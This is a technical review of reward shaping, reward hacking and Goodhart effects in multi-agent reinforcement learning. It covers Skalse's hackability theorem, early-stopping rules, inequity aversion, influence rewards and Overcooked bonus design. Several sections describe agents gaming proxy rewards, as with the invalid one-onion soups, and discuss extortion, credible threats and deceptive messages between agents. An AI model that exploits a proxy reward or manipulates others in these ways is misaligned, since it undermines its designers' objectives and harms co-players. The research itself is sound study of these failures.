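In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and potential-based shaping doesn't change that. Suppose the game is repeated with γ = 0.9, and the designer gives a potential of 2 to the state that follows mutual cooperation and 0 to every other state. An agent receives an extra 1.8 when both first cooperate. Each further round of mutual cooperation then reduces its reward by 0.2, and these reductions, discounted back to the first round, add up to exactly 1.8. If cooperation ends in the next round instead, the agent loses 2, which also discounts to 1.8. Either way, the bonus adds nothing to the agent's total discounted reward.

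A reward that makes agents cooperate where defection was the only equilibrium must therefore change the equilibria, so the designer loses the guarantee. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved a related result for one-round games. He considered changes that turn each player's payoff in each outcome into a new payoff without using the other players' payoffs. The only such changes that preserve the equilibria of every game are multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do, or doing both. Reward exchange is not among the changes he considered because it mixes the players' payoffs.

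Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma train on the sum of their rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, but they are playing a different game. He accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but wants researchers to report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving it. The distinction is easy to lose because people use the word "shaping" for both. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for individual agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise undesirable conventions. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that many of the rewards designers add in practice, such as the event bonuses in the cooking game Overcooked, are not potential-based.

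### How shaping affects which equilibrium agents learn

When a game has several equilibria, shaping that preserves all of them can still affect which one the agents reach. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates already include the potentials. A single Q-learner that explores enough eventually corrects bad initial estimates. With several learners, early estimates affect what all the agents experience, and the group may settle on a different equilibrium.

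Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe state, with a reward of 9, and a state in which both agents must pick one of two actions. They get 10 if their actions match and −10 if not. The three equilibria are taking the safe option and matching on either action. Over 100 runs, the unshaped agents ended up matching 72% of the time. With potentials that favoured matching, they matched 100% of the time. With potentials that favoured mismatching, they never matched, but settled on the safe option instead of learning to mismatch, probably because they tried mismatching early, received −10 and learned to avoid the risky state.

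The researchers then tried a bonus that was not potential-based. The agents received 30 for entering the mismatch state, and this was never subtracted later. Ignoring a smaller bonus that both outcomes received, a mismatch was now worth 20 and a match only 10, so the agents learned to mismatch. In the original reward, this left them 20 below the best equilibrium, compared with 1 below under bad potentials.

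Equilibrium selection also matters in repeated social dilemmas, where retaliation can sustain cooperation. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, study two households that want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, each bears a congestion cost of 1. If one moves to another time, it bears a cost of 1 + p and the other bears none. With p between 0 and 1, moving reduces the total cost but never benefits the household that moves. In the repeated game, taking turns is also an equilibrium if the discount factor exceeds p. In simulations with p = 0.5, most populations failed to cooperate when the discount factor was 0.51, and more learned to take turns when it was 0.95.

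Perera and colleagues then added a bonus for agents that cooperated while their own cost and the group's cost were below average. With the bonus, populations reached turn-taking from a wider range of starting points. But the bonus is not potential-based, so Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not show that it leaves the equilibria unchanged. Households without the bonus also sometimes gained disproportionately from the cooperation of those that had it.

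### When two rewards can disagree

Once a designer changes the game, the question is how far the new reward can diverge from the objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

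J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π' increases the total reward under one function and decreases it under the other, and unhackable if no such policies exist.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 for the owner, while cleaning only the attic earns 1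 under both, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this almost always happens. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state. It covers all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected total. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but identical rankings matter here because a common reward ranks policies exactly as social welfare does.

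A policy's expected total is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted, and adding the results. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of these visit counts. An agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can shift these counts slightly in any direction. Unless two reward functions point the same way, some small shift increases one total and reduces the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these sets still leave room to move in every direction.

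For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to the trained policy and one reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable for that pair.

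*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theorem from rewards to transition models, which describe how an environment responds to actions. On large sets of policies, if two models rank policies differently, some change of policy will nearly always be an improvement under one model but not under the other. In a game, co-players are part of the environment, so a change that looks like an improvement against earlier co-players may be a mistake against the current ones, even if the reward is perfect.

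The definition of hackability is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversal, including those that no learner would come across. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but this is not a practical concern. A hackable reward may work well in practice, so it helps to check which reversals an agent could exploit.

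### A reversal under reward exchange

The following example is derived from the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and is not a published result. Suppose each agent keeps a share s = 0.6 of its reward. This is below the self-interest level of 3/4, so cooperation is dominant. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, agent 1's training reward is 1 + 0.6p + 1.4q, while social welfare is 2 + 2p + 2q.

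| Agent 1 | Partner | Agent 1's training reward | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Always cooperates | 2.4 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates half the time | 2.3 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Always cooperates | 3 | 6 |

Agent 1 does better in the first row than in the second, although welfare is lower. This is consistent with cooperation being dominant, because agent 1 gains 0.6 by switching from defection to cooperation against any fixed partner. But it gains 1.4 if its partner makes the same switch, so it would defect if that got enough extra cooperation from its partner.

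For any s, agent 1's training reward is 1 + (3 − 4s)p + (4s − 1)q. The last column of the next table shows how much the partner's probability of cooperating must rise to keep this reward the same when agent 1 switches to defection. To keep welfare the same, that probability would have to rise by 1.

| Share kept (s) | Gain from own cooperation | Gain from partner's cooperation | Rise in q that makes up for defecting |
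|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.11 |

The reversal matters only if agent 1 can influence its partner, which it can't do in a single round with simultaneous choices but may be able to do in repeated play or while the partner is still learning. Earlier experiments with learning-aware agents produced extortion of this kind, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer a co-player's learning. In its repeated Stag Hunt, 90% of ordinary pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, with an average reward of 1.30. When one agent took the other's learning into account, both consistently learned to hunt the stag and averaged about 3.96, because they wanted the same outcome and influence helped them reach it.

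Agent 1 prefers mutual cooperation to any other outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, as long as s is below 3/4. It would exploit the reversal only if it could not get full cooperation by cooperating itself, for instance because its partner responded better to threats than to kindness. A partner that is also under reward exchange is less likely to respond this way, since cooperation is then dominant for it as well.

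At s = 1/2, both agents train on a common reward and the reversal disappears. A designer might instead choose s just below the self-interest level to make credit assignment easier, but this leaves agents more opportunity to gain by manipulating one another.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

A designer who knows that a proxy is hackable still does not know when in training the harm will occur. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same space of visit counts to explain why a proxy often helps at first and does damage later. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions. An optimiser that starts inside moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. When the optimiser reaches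 a face and can go no further in that direction, it moves along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a single controller in the Prisoner's Dilemma sets both agents' probabilities of cooperating, p and q. It tries to maximise agent 1's game reward, 1 − p + 3q, but the true objective is social welfare. The possible policies form a square, and the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are about 63° apart. From the middle of the square, the steepest path for agent 1's reward raises q three times as fast as it lowers p.

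| Point on the path | p | q | Agent 1's game reward | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Edge of the square | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| End | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Welfare rises while the partner becomes more cooperative. Once the partner always cooperates, the controller can increase agent 1's reward only by making agent 1 defect more often, and the gain in welfare disappears.

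Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, decision trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated the first as the true reward, and created ten proxies that moved step by step from the first towards the second. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure depends on how the proxies were generated and includes even tiny drops, so it doesn't predict how often a reward designed by a person would fail. It does show that the pattern can occur without noise or an adversary. Drops were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when agents gave most weight to immediate rewards.

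### Stopping early

If harm comes late in training, a designer might avoid it by stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know the true reward but does know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Their rule stops training once the proxy's rate of increase, per unit of distance travelled in the space of visit counts, falls below sin(θ) times its steepest possible rate. Until then, no reward function within that angle can be falling, so the true reward can't be either.

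In the example above, the proxy's steepest rate is √10, or about 3.16, and with θ at 63° the threshold is about 2.83. Along the edge of the square, the proxy rises at a rate of only 1, so the rule stops training where welfare along the training path peaks, at 4.67. The rule cannot reach the maximum welfare of 6, because it only determines where training stops on that path.

Caution can also forgo gains in welfare. Suppose the same controller maximises agent 1's training reward with s = 0.6, which is about 22° from welfare. Its path reaches the edge at a welfare of 5.43 and then continues to a welfare of 6. A designer who knew the exact angle would let it continue, but one who allowed for 30° would stop it at the edge, because the rate there is 0.6, below the threshold of about 0.76.

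When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in their environments, it prevented every drop but meant forgoing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, and estimating visit counts is resource-intensive in large environments.

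Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with a correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the states and actions of a trusted reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function with that correlation. In practice, the agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's visit counts. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r, about 0.48 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5. In five environments, this produced better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalised departures. The guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference policy already visits, so it does not cover cooperation if the reference agents always defect.

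*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limiting optimisation, using a more abstract model. In that model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capability is limited, even a proxy with little such information can improve on the status quo.

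These accounts of early stopping and limited optimisation all assume a single optimiser, and independent learners can behave differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's game reward is 63° from welfare, so a single optimiser would raise welfare at first. But each independent learner controls only its own probability of cooperating, and lowers it. If both start with a probability of 1/2, welfare falls from the first step, eventually dropping from 4 to 2, so stopping early can only limit the loss. Reward exchange with s below 3/4 makes both learners cooperate more, even though the training reward is still hackable at s = 0.6.

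## Rewards for equality, guilt and influence

Reward exchange gives each agent a share of what its co-players earn. Some designers instead reward a trait they associate with cooperation, such as equal incomes, reluctance to harm a partner, or influence over what others do. These rewards often help, but an agent can sometimes acquire the trait without benefiting the group.

### Inequity aversion

People in economic experiments often give up money to avoid an unequal outcome, and in 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this preference. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied it to learning agents. If N agents earn r₁ to r_N, agent i's training reward is

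r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over its co-players. The first penalty grows as co-players get ahead of the agent, and the second grows as the agent gets ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both penalties are zero when the agents cooperate and earn 3 each, and when they defect and earn 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 while the other earns 0, so its training reward is 4 − 4β. If β is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. But an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −4α, which is less than the 1 it would get by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the weights. Inequity aversion can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt,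 but it cannot make cooperation dominant.

In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. They trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, a game similar to Commons Harvest. Agents in both games could fire a beam that reduced their own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent they hit by 50.

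Guilt helped in Clean Up because an agent that has eaten more apples than its co-players can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, which lets apples grow for the others. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned consistently and the group earned a large total reward. Part of the benefit came from timing, because an agent receives the penalty as soon as it pulls ahead, long before a dirty river reduces its harvest. When the researchers delayed the penalty, it stopped helping. Envy did not help, because penalizing an agent for picking apples does not make cleaning more attractive.

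In Harvest, where agents need to show restraint, envy worked better than guilt. Guilt brought only a small improvement, because the penalty depended too much on how the apples were arranged. An agent that overharvests gets ahead of the others, so an envious co-player has an immediate reason to fine it. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. However, each successful fine removed 51 from the group's total reward, and Hughes and colleagues describe this form of cooperation as grossly inefficient.

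They also describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Guilt resolved the dilemma in Clean Up only when a large proportion of the group had it, since a guilty agent will clean for co-players that never clean. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) makes a similar objection to inequity aversion and related methods, which may lead agents to limit the harm they do to others but give them no way to restrain co-players that don't.

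### Equality without welfare

Agents can also reduce inequality by destroying what others have. Hughes and colleagues tested this in a small game with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the uneaten apples from the richer agent's room. Pressing it gained the poorer agent no apples, and purely selfish agents never did it, but envious agents did. If the rooms start with 20 and 10 apples and the poorer agent presses the button after both have eaten 10, they end up equal, but they have eaten 20 apples in total instead of 30. This is a causal Goodhart failure, since cooperation tends to produce both equality and welfare, but equality alone need not produce welfare. Hughes and colleagues present the result as a success because they wanted a model of human preferences, and people in experiments also give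 up money for equality.

Guilt can lead to a similar loss. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports that in Clean Up, agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating apples. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. The quickest way to avoid the penalty is not to eat, and a group in which nobody eats is perfectly equal. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Their total return was −1,935, which is what about 38 successful fines per episode would produce if nobody ate any apples.

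The researchers reduced the problem in Clean Up by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the comparison, so that a cleaner no longer looked so badly off. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their total was only about 12% below that of the most productive agents in the study, which trained on their own reward plus a multiple of their co-players' average. Those agents collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest of them got nothing. Equality can therefore be worth some loss in total reward, depending on how the designer measures welfare. But cooperation collapsed when agents could see only part of the map, because they compared positions with different surroundings and reacted to gaps that did not exist.

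Inequity aversion also assumes that agents who behave equally well will earn about the same. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. The low-reward agents were bound to earn less, and inequity aversion penalised them so heavily that they stopped moving. The paper also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of its reward to its co-players' average differs from a target, here equality. Both types of agent then fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since a hit removed a richer agent for 25 steps and narrowed the gap.

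Their solution is to score each agent relative to its own best and worst results. They illustrate this with two suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that suspect betrays the other, the betrayer gets 5 years and the victim gets 3. The betrayer still has a normalised score of 1, because 5 years is their best possible outcome, and the victim has a score of 0, because 3 years is their worst. In Harvest, agents using normalised scores and local information all took part in harvesting, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others.

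The normalised score also has a weakness, because it depends on the best and worst running totals that an agent has reached so far. Suppose both agents started at zero. One has 2 now and has never had more, so it scores 1. The other once had 10 and now has 5, so it scores 0.5. The poorer agent is therefore treated as better off, because its total is measured against a lower best.

### Taking the guilt weight from human data

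Designers usually choose weights such as α and β by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive one from human behaviour. In their game, two agents take turns choosing, on behalf of both, between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. If the deciding agent chooses the lottery, each agent gets its own draw, and the decider's training reward, apart from a scaling factor, is

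own payoff − w × max(0, the lottery's expected value − the partner's payoff).

The weight w comes from a study of 40 people who made similar choices and rated their happiness as they went. A participant's happiness fell more after a partner's bad outcome when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated the size of this effect as 1.118, and trained agents with this weight and three others.

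| Guilt weight (w) | Safe choices | Social welfare | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 0.46 | 18.4 | 1.55 |

People chose the safe option at a rate of 0.48 when a partner was affected, so the estimated weight came closest to human behaviour. But the evidence for this weight is very weak. Its standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the p-value is 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the number as a starting assumption. The units also don't match, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome but the agents use it to multiply a shortfall in payoff. The researchers trained each version with only one random seed, so their 1,000 evaluation episodes with those agents don't show how much the results would vary if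 they trained the agents again.

The fall in welfare from 22.7 to 18.4 is also hard to interpret. Mehta and Shah define welfare as the sum of the agents' returns but do not specify whether those returns include the guilt penalty. The penalty averaged about 2.9 with the estimated weight, so it could account for most of the fall.

Some loss of expected payoff is likely in any case, because the game is not a social dilemma. Both agents face the same options, so the option with the higher expected value for the decider also has the higher expected value for its partner. Suppose the safe option gives each agent 10 and the lottery gives 19 or 5, with an expected value of 12. The pair's expected total is then 24 from the lottery and 20 from the safe option. With w = 1.118, an expected penalty of about 3.9 reduces the lottery's value to the decider to 8.1, so the decider chooses the safe option.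 With w = 0.5, it would still choose the lottery.

A designer who wanted the largest expected total should therefore set the guilt weight to zero, but one who thought it wrong to impose risks on a partner might accept a lower total in return for fewer bad outcomes and less inequality. Mehta and Shah's target, the human rate of safe choices, is harder to defend as an end in itself. An agent that ignored the payoffs and chose the safe option at random 48% of the time would match it. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risking their own money, in which case a guilt term could reproduce their choices but would misrepresent their motive.

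### Rewarding influence

Inequity aversion requires agents to know or estimate one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward that depends only on actions. An agent trains on a weighted sum of its game reward and an influence reward, which measures how much its action changed what its co-players were likely to do. For each co-player, the influence reward is

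Σ p(a | own action) × log [p(a | own action) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the co-player's possible actions a. The probability p(a | own action) takes the agent's actual action into account, while p(a) is an average over the actions the agent might have taken in the same situation. The reward is zero if the co-player would have behaved the same way regardless.

Suppose an agent steps forward or stays still with equal probability, and its co-player walks away with probability 0.9 if the agent steps forward and 0.1 if the agent stays still. The average probability of walking away is 0.5, so stepping forward earns an influence reward of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward is the same whether the co-player leaves because the agent has shown it where to find apples or because the agent looks ready to fire its beam. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex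 Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the method rewards influence whether or not it benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues also accept that agents may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

In their own experiments, the influence reward mostly helped. In one test, an agent was trapped in a box while another could either open the box or eat apples from an unlimited supply. Ordinary agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening it gives the trapped agent many more things to do, so in this case the most influential action also helps that agent. In Clean Up, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Co-players that couldn't see the apples could then tell from its movements whether any had grown.

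The table compares the total rewards with those that Hughes and colleagues obtained using inequity aversion.

| Added reward | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than no added reward, but none did better than inequity aversion in both games. The Harvest results leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the total rises when there is one fewer harvester. The benefit may depend on the implementation. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the influence reward hardly improved the total in its version of Clean Up or in a game about collecting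 coins.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer than influence through actions, because a listener that trains only on its game reward can ignore messages and should learn to respond only to those that help it. They found that agents influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations cover runs with many different settings, though, so they may arise partly because agents in well-trained groups both listen more and earn more.

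A credible threat would also pass this test. A listener may do better by obeying the threat than by ignoring it, but it would do better still without the threat. An agent could also deceive its listeners. Jaques and colleagues expect repeated play to discourage this, because an agent that sends false messages loses its influence, but they acknowledge that this may not hold when agents meet only once. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) similarly warns that rewarding language-model agents for persuasion may make them more influential without making the resulting beliefs any truer.

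### How large the added reward should be

Even a helpful trait can receive too much weight. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studied ten Q-learners that met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Each agent had a good or bad reputation that its partners could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners who had a good reputation and defecting against the rest. This rule can sustain cooperation in theory, but the Q-learners mostly defected.

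The researchers then added an introspective reward, which is what an agent would earn by playing against a copy of itself. With a weight of h on introspection, the training reward is

(1 − h) × (payoff from the actual partner) + h × (payoff from playing itself).

If an agent takes the same action in both encounters, cooperating lowers its reward by 1 in the first but raises it from 0 to 4 in the second. Cooperating therefore gives the higher weighted reward when h is above 1/5. In the experiments, cooperation increased until h reached 0.8, then fell to about half when h was 1. (The paper's formula has the two weights the other way round, but in the text and results, 1 means pure introspection.) Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the decline to noise. The imaginary encounter uses the agent's own reputation, so the agent may be rewarded for how it would treat itself rather than for how it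 treated a partner with a different reputation.

Introspection also left the agents with a coordination problem. Agents that cooperate only with "good" partners can do well against copies of themselves, as can agents that cooperate only with "bad" partners, but the two types may not cooperate with each other. At a weight of 0.6, which the paper elsewhere calls optimal, agents used one of these two strategies almost 90% of the time, yet cooperation reached only 75%. Fixing 5% of the population to cooperate only with "good" partners raised cooperation to at least 90%.

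A weight that works well in one game may also do harm in another. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents that did not know exactly which game they were playing. Two agents with 4 coins each could keep their coins or contribute them to a fund, which multiplied the contributions by a factor f and divided the result equally. At f = 1.5, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At f = 3.5, contributing is best for each agent and for the pair. At f = 0.5, contributing loses coins, and the agents end up with 2 each if both contribute and 4 each if neither does. The agents saw f with a random error that had a standard deviation of 2. In one version, their training reward put a fixed weight of 0.9 on the introspective payoff, which each agent calculated from the f it saw. The table shows how often agents contributed.

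| True value of f | f known | f uncertain | f uncertain, with introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Introspection increased contributions in every game, including the one where contributing is wasteful. An agent playing against itself gets 4f coins if it contributes and 4 if it keeps its coins, so the introspective reward favours contributing whenever the observed f is above 1. When the true f is 0.5, an error of this size raises the observed f above 1 about 40% of the time.

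The added reward could still be worthwhile overall. At f = 0.5, each contribution costs the pair 2 coins, so raising the contribution rate from 0.09 to 0.31 loses them about 0.9 coins per round. At f = 3.5, each contribution gains the pair 10 coins, so raising the rate from 0.40 to 0.78 gains them about 7.6 coins per round. If agents played only these two games, at these rates, the added reward would reduce their total only if more than about nine in ten games had f = 0.5.

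The effect also depended on the other agents in the population. Orzan and colleagues added reputations and some agents that followed a fixed cooperative rule. When half the population followed this rule, introspection lowered the contribution rate at f = 0.5 from 0.34 to 0.15.

### Adjusting the weight to the co-player

Kong and colleagues respond to the problem of exploitation by letting each agent decide how much to give each co-player. At every step, an agent gives away part of its own reward, so the total stays the same. The share it gives to a particular co-player is

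(value of the co-player's action − value expected from it) / ((N − 1) × (value of its best action − value of its worst action)).

All of these are values to the giver, assuming that everyone else acts as they did. To calculate the expected value, the giver estimates what the co-player can see and uses that to predict its behaviour. If the result is negative, the co-player gets nothing. Kong and colleagues describe this as a model of empathy, which in their view depends on how friendly the other party has been.

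In Clean Up, an agent using this method gave more to a co-player that always cleaned than to one that always collected apples. When four such agents played together, one did all the cleaning and received the most gifts. After gifts, the group scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. Agents trained on the group's total reward scored 0.50 but earned more in total. Kong and colleagues report that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of agents using the method learned to cooperate about 93% of the time.

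This method protects the giver better than a fixed guilt weight does, but it rewards cooperation only to the extent that the agent didn't expect it. In a two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent expects its co-player to cooperate with probability p and the co-player does cooperate, the co-player receives a share 1 − p of the agent's reward. A co-player with p = 0.2 therefore gets 80% of the reward, while a more dependable one with p = 0.9 gets only 10%. If the agent's predictions became perfect, it would give reliable cooperators nothing.

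The formula also counts only what a co-player does for the giver. Suppose a co-player can do nothing or take an action that lowers a third agent's reward by 5 and raises the giver's by 1. If the giver expected the co-player to do nothing, the harmful action earns the co-player the largest possible share, even though the group's total reward falls by 4.

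## Which event earns a bonus and which agent receives it

Designers can also reward events that normally lead to success, such as putting an ingredient into a pot. Most of these bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which behaviour is best. If a bonus rewards the wrong event, agents may repeat that event pointlessly. If the bonus goes to the wrong agent, another agent whose help is essential may never learn to help.

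### Soups that nobody ordered

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, by Dogan Urgun and Gokhan Gungor, shows both problems in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs cook and deliver soups. In a layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs, a supplier and a cook. The supplier has to pass onions and dishes across the counter to the cook, who can reach the pots. Delivering a soup with three onions earns a reward of 20, which the chefs split equally. The cook can start cooking with fewer onions, but the resulting soup earns no delivery reward.

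The game has three built-in bonuses: 3 for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each goes to the chef that performs the action, and the soup bonus doesn't depend on whether the soup matches the order. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

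The size of the bonuses helps to explain this. A one-onion soup earns the cook 3 for the onion and 5 for the soup, or 8 in total. A valid three-onion soup earns it 9 for the onions, 5 for the soup and 10 from the delivery, or 24 in total. The cook gets 8 per onion either way, but it gets the reward sooner with one-onion soups because it doesn't have to wait for two more onions.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, revise the reward in several steps. The table shows one training run of each reward version. The second and third columns give the reward a chef gets for an invalid action, relative to standing still.

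| Reward | Starting an invalid soup | Picking up an invalid soup | Return from valid soups | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid actions | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for onions added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Credit to the supplier for valid soups added | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

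Penalties alone ended the invalid soups, but the chefs then delivered nothing. They began to deliver valid soups when the supplier also received part of the bonus for each onion that went into a pot. That version also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

The final version averaged 87.2 over five new training runs, compared with 128.7 in the run shown here. Part of the drop is probably a regressional Goodhart effect, since choosing the version with the best score also selects for luck.

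### Paying only the cook

A more direct test changed only which chef received each built-in bonus, so the team's total bonus for the same behaviour stayed the same. Chefs that split every bonus equally averaged a return of 65.6 over five training runs, or about three valid soups per episode. The average was 0.4 when each bonus went only to the chef that performed the action.

Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with their final reward, which gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for each onion that went into a pot. They moved the supplier's 1.5 to the cook and left everything else unchanged. The average return again fell to 0.4, a drop of 67.7, and useful ingredients reaching the pots fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Only the supplier can provide ingredients in this layout, and it mostly stopped doing so without a share of the bonus.

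The supplier still stood to gain from sending onions, because it would receive half of the delivery reward for every valid soup. But a valid soup takes three onions, a dish and a competent cook, and untrained agents rarely make one. Agents that trained on the delivery reward alone never delivered a valid soup. A bonus of 1.5 per onion gave the supplier a reward to learn from long before the first delivery.

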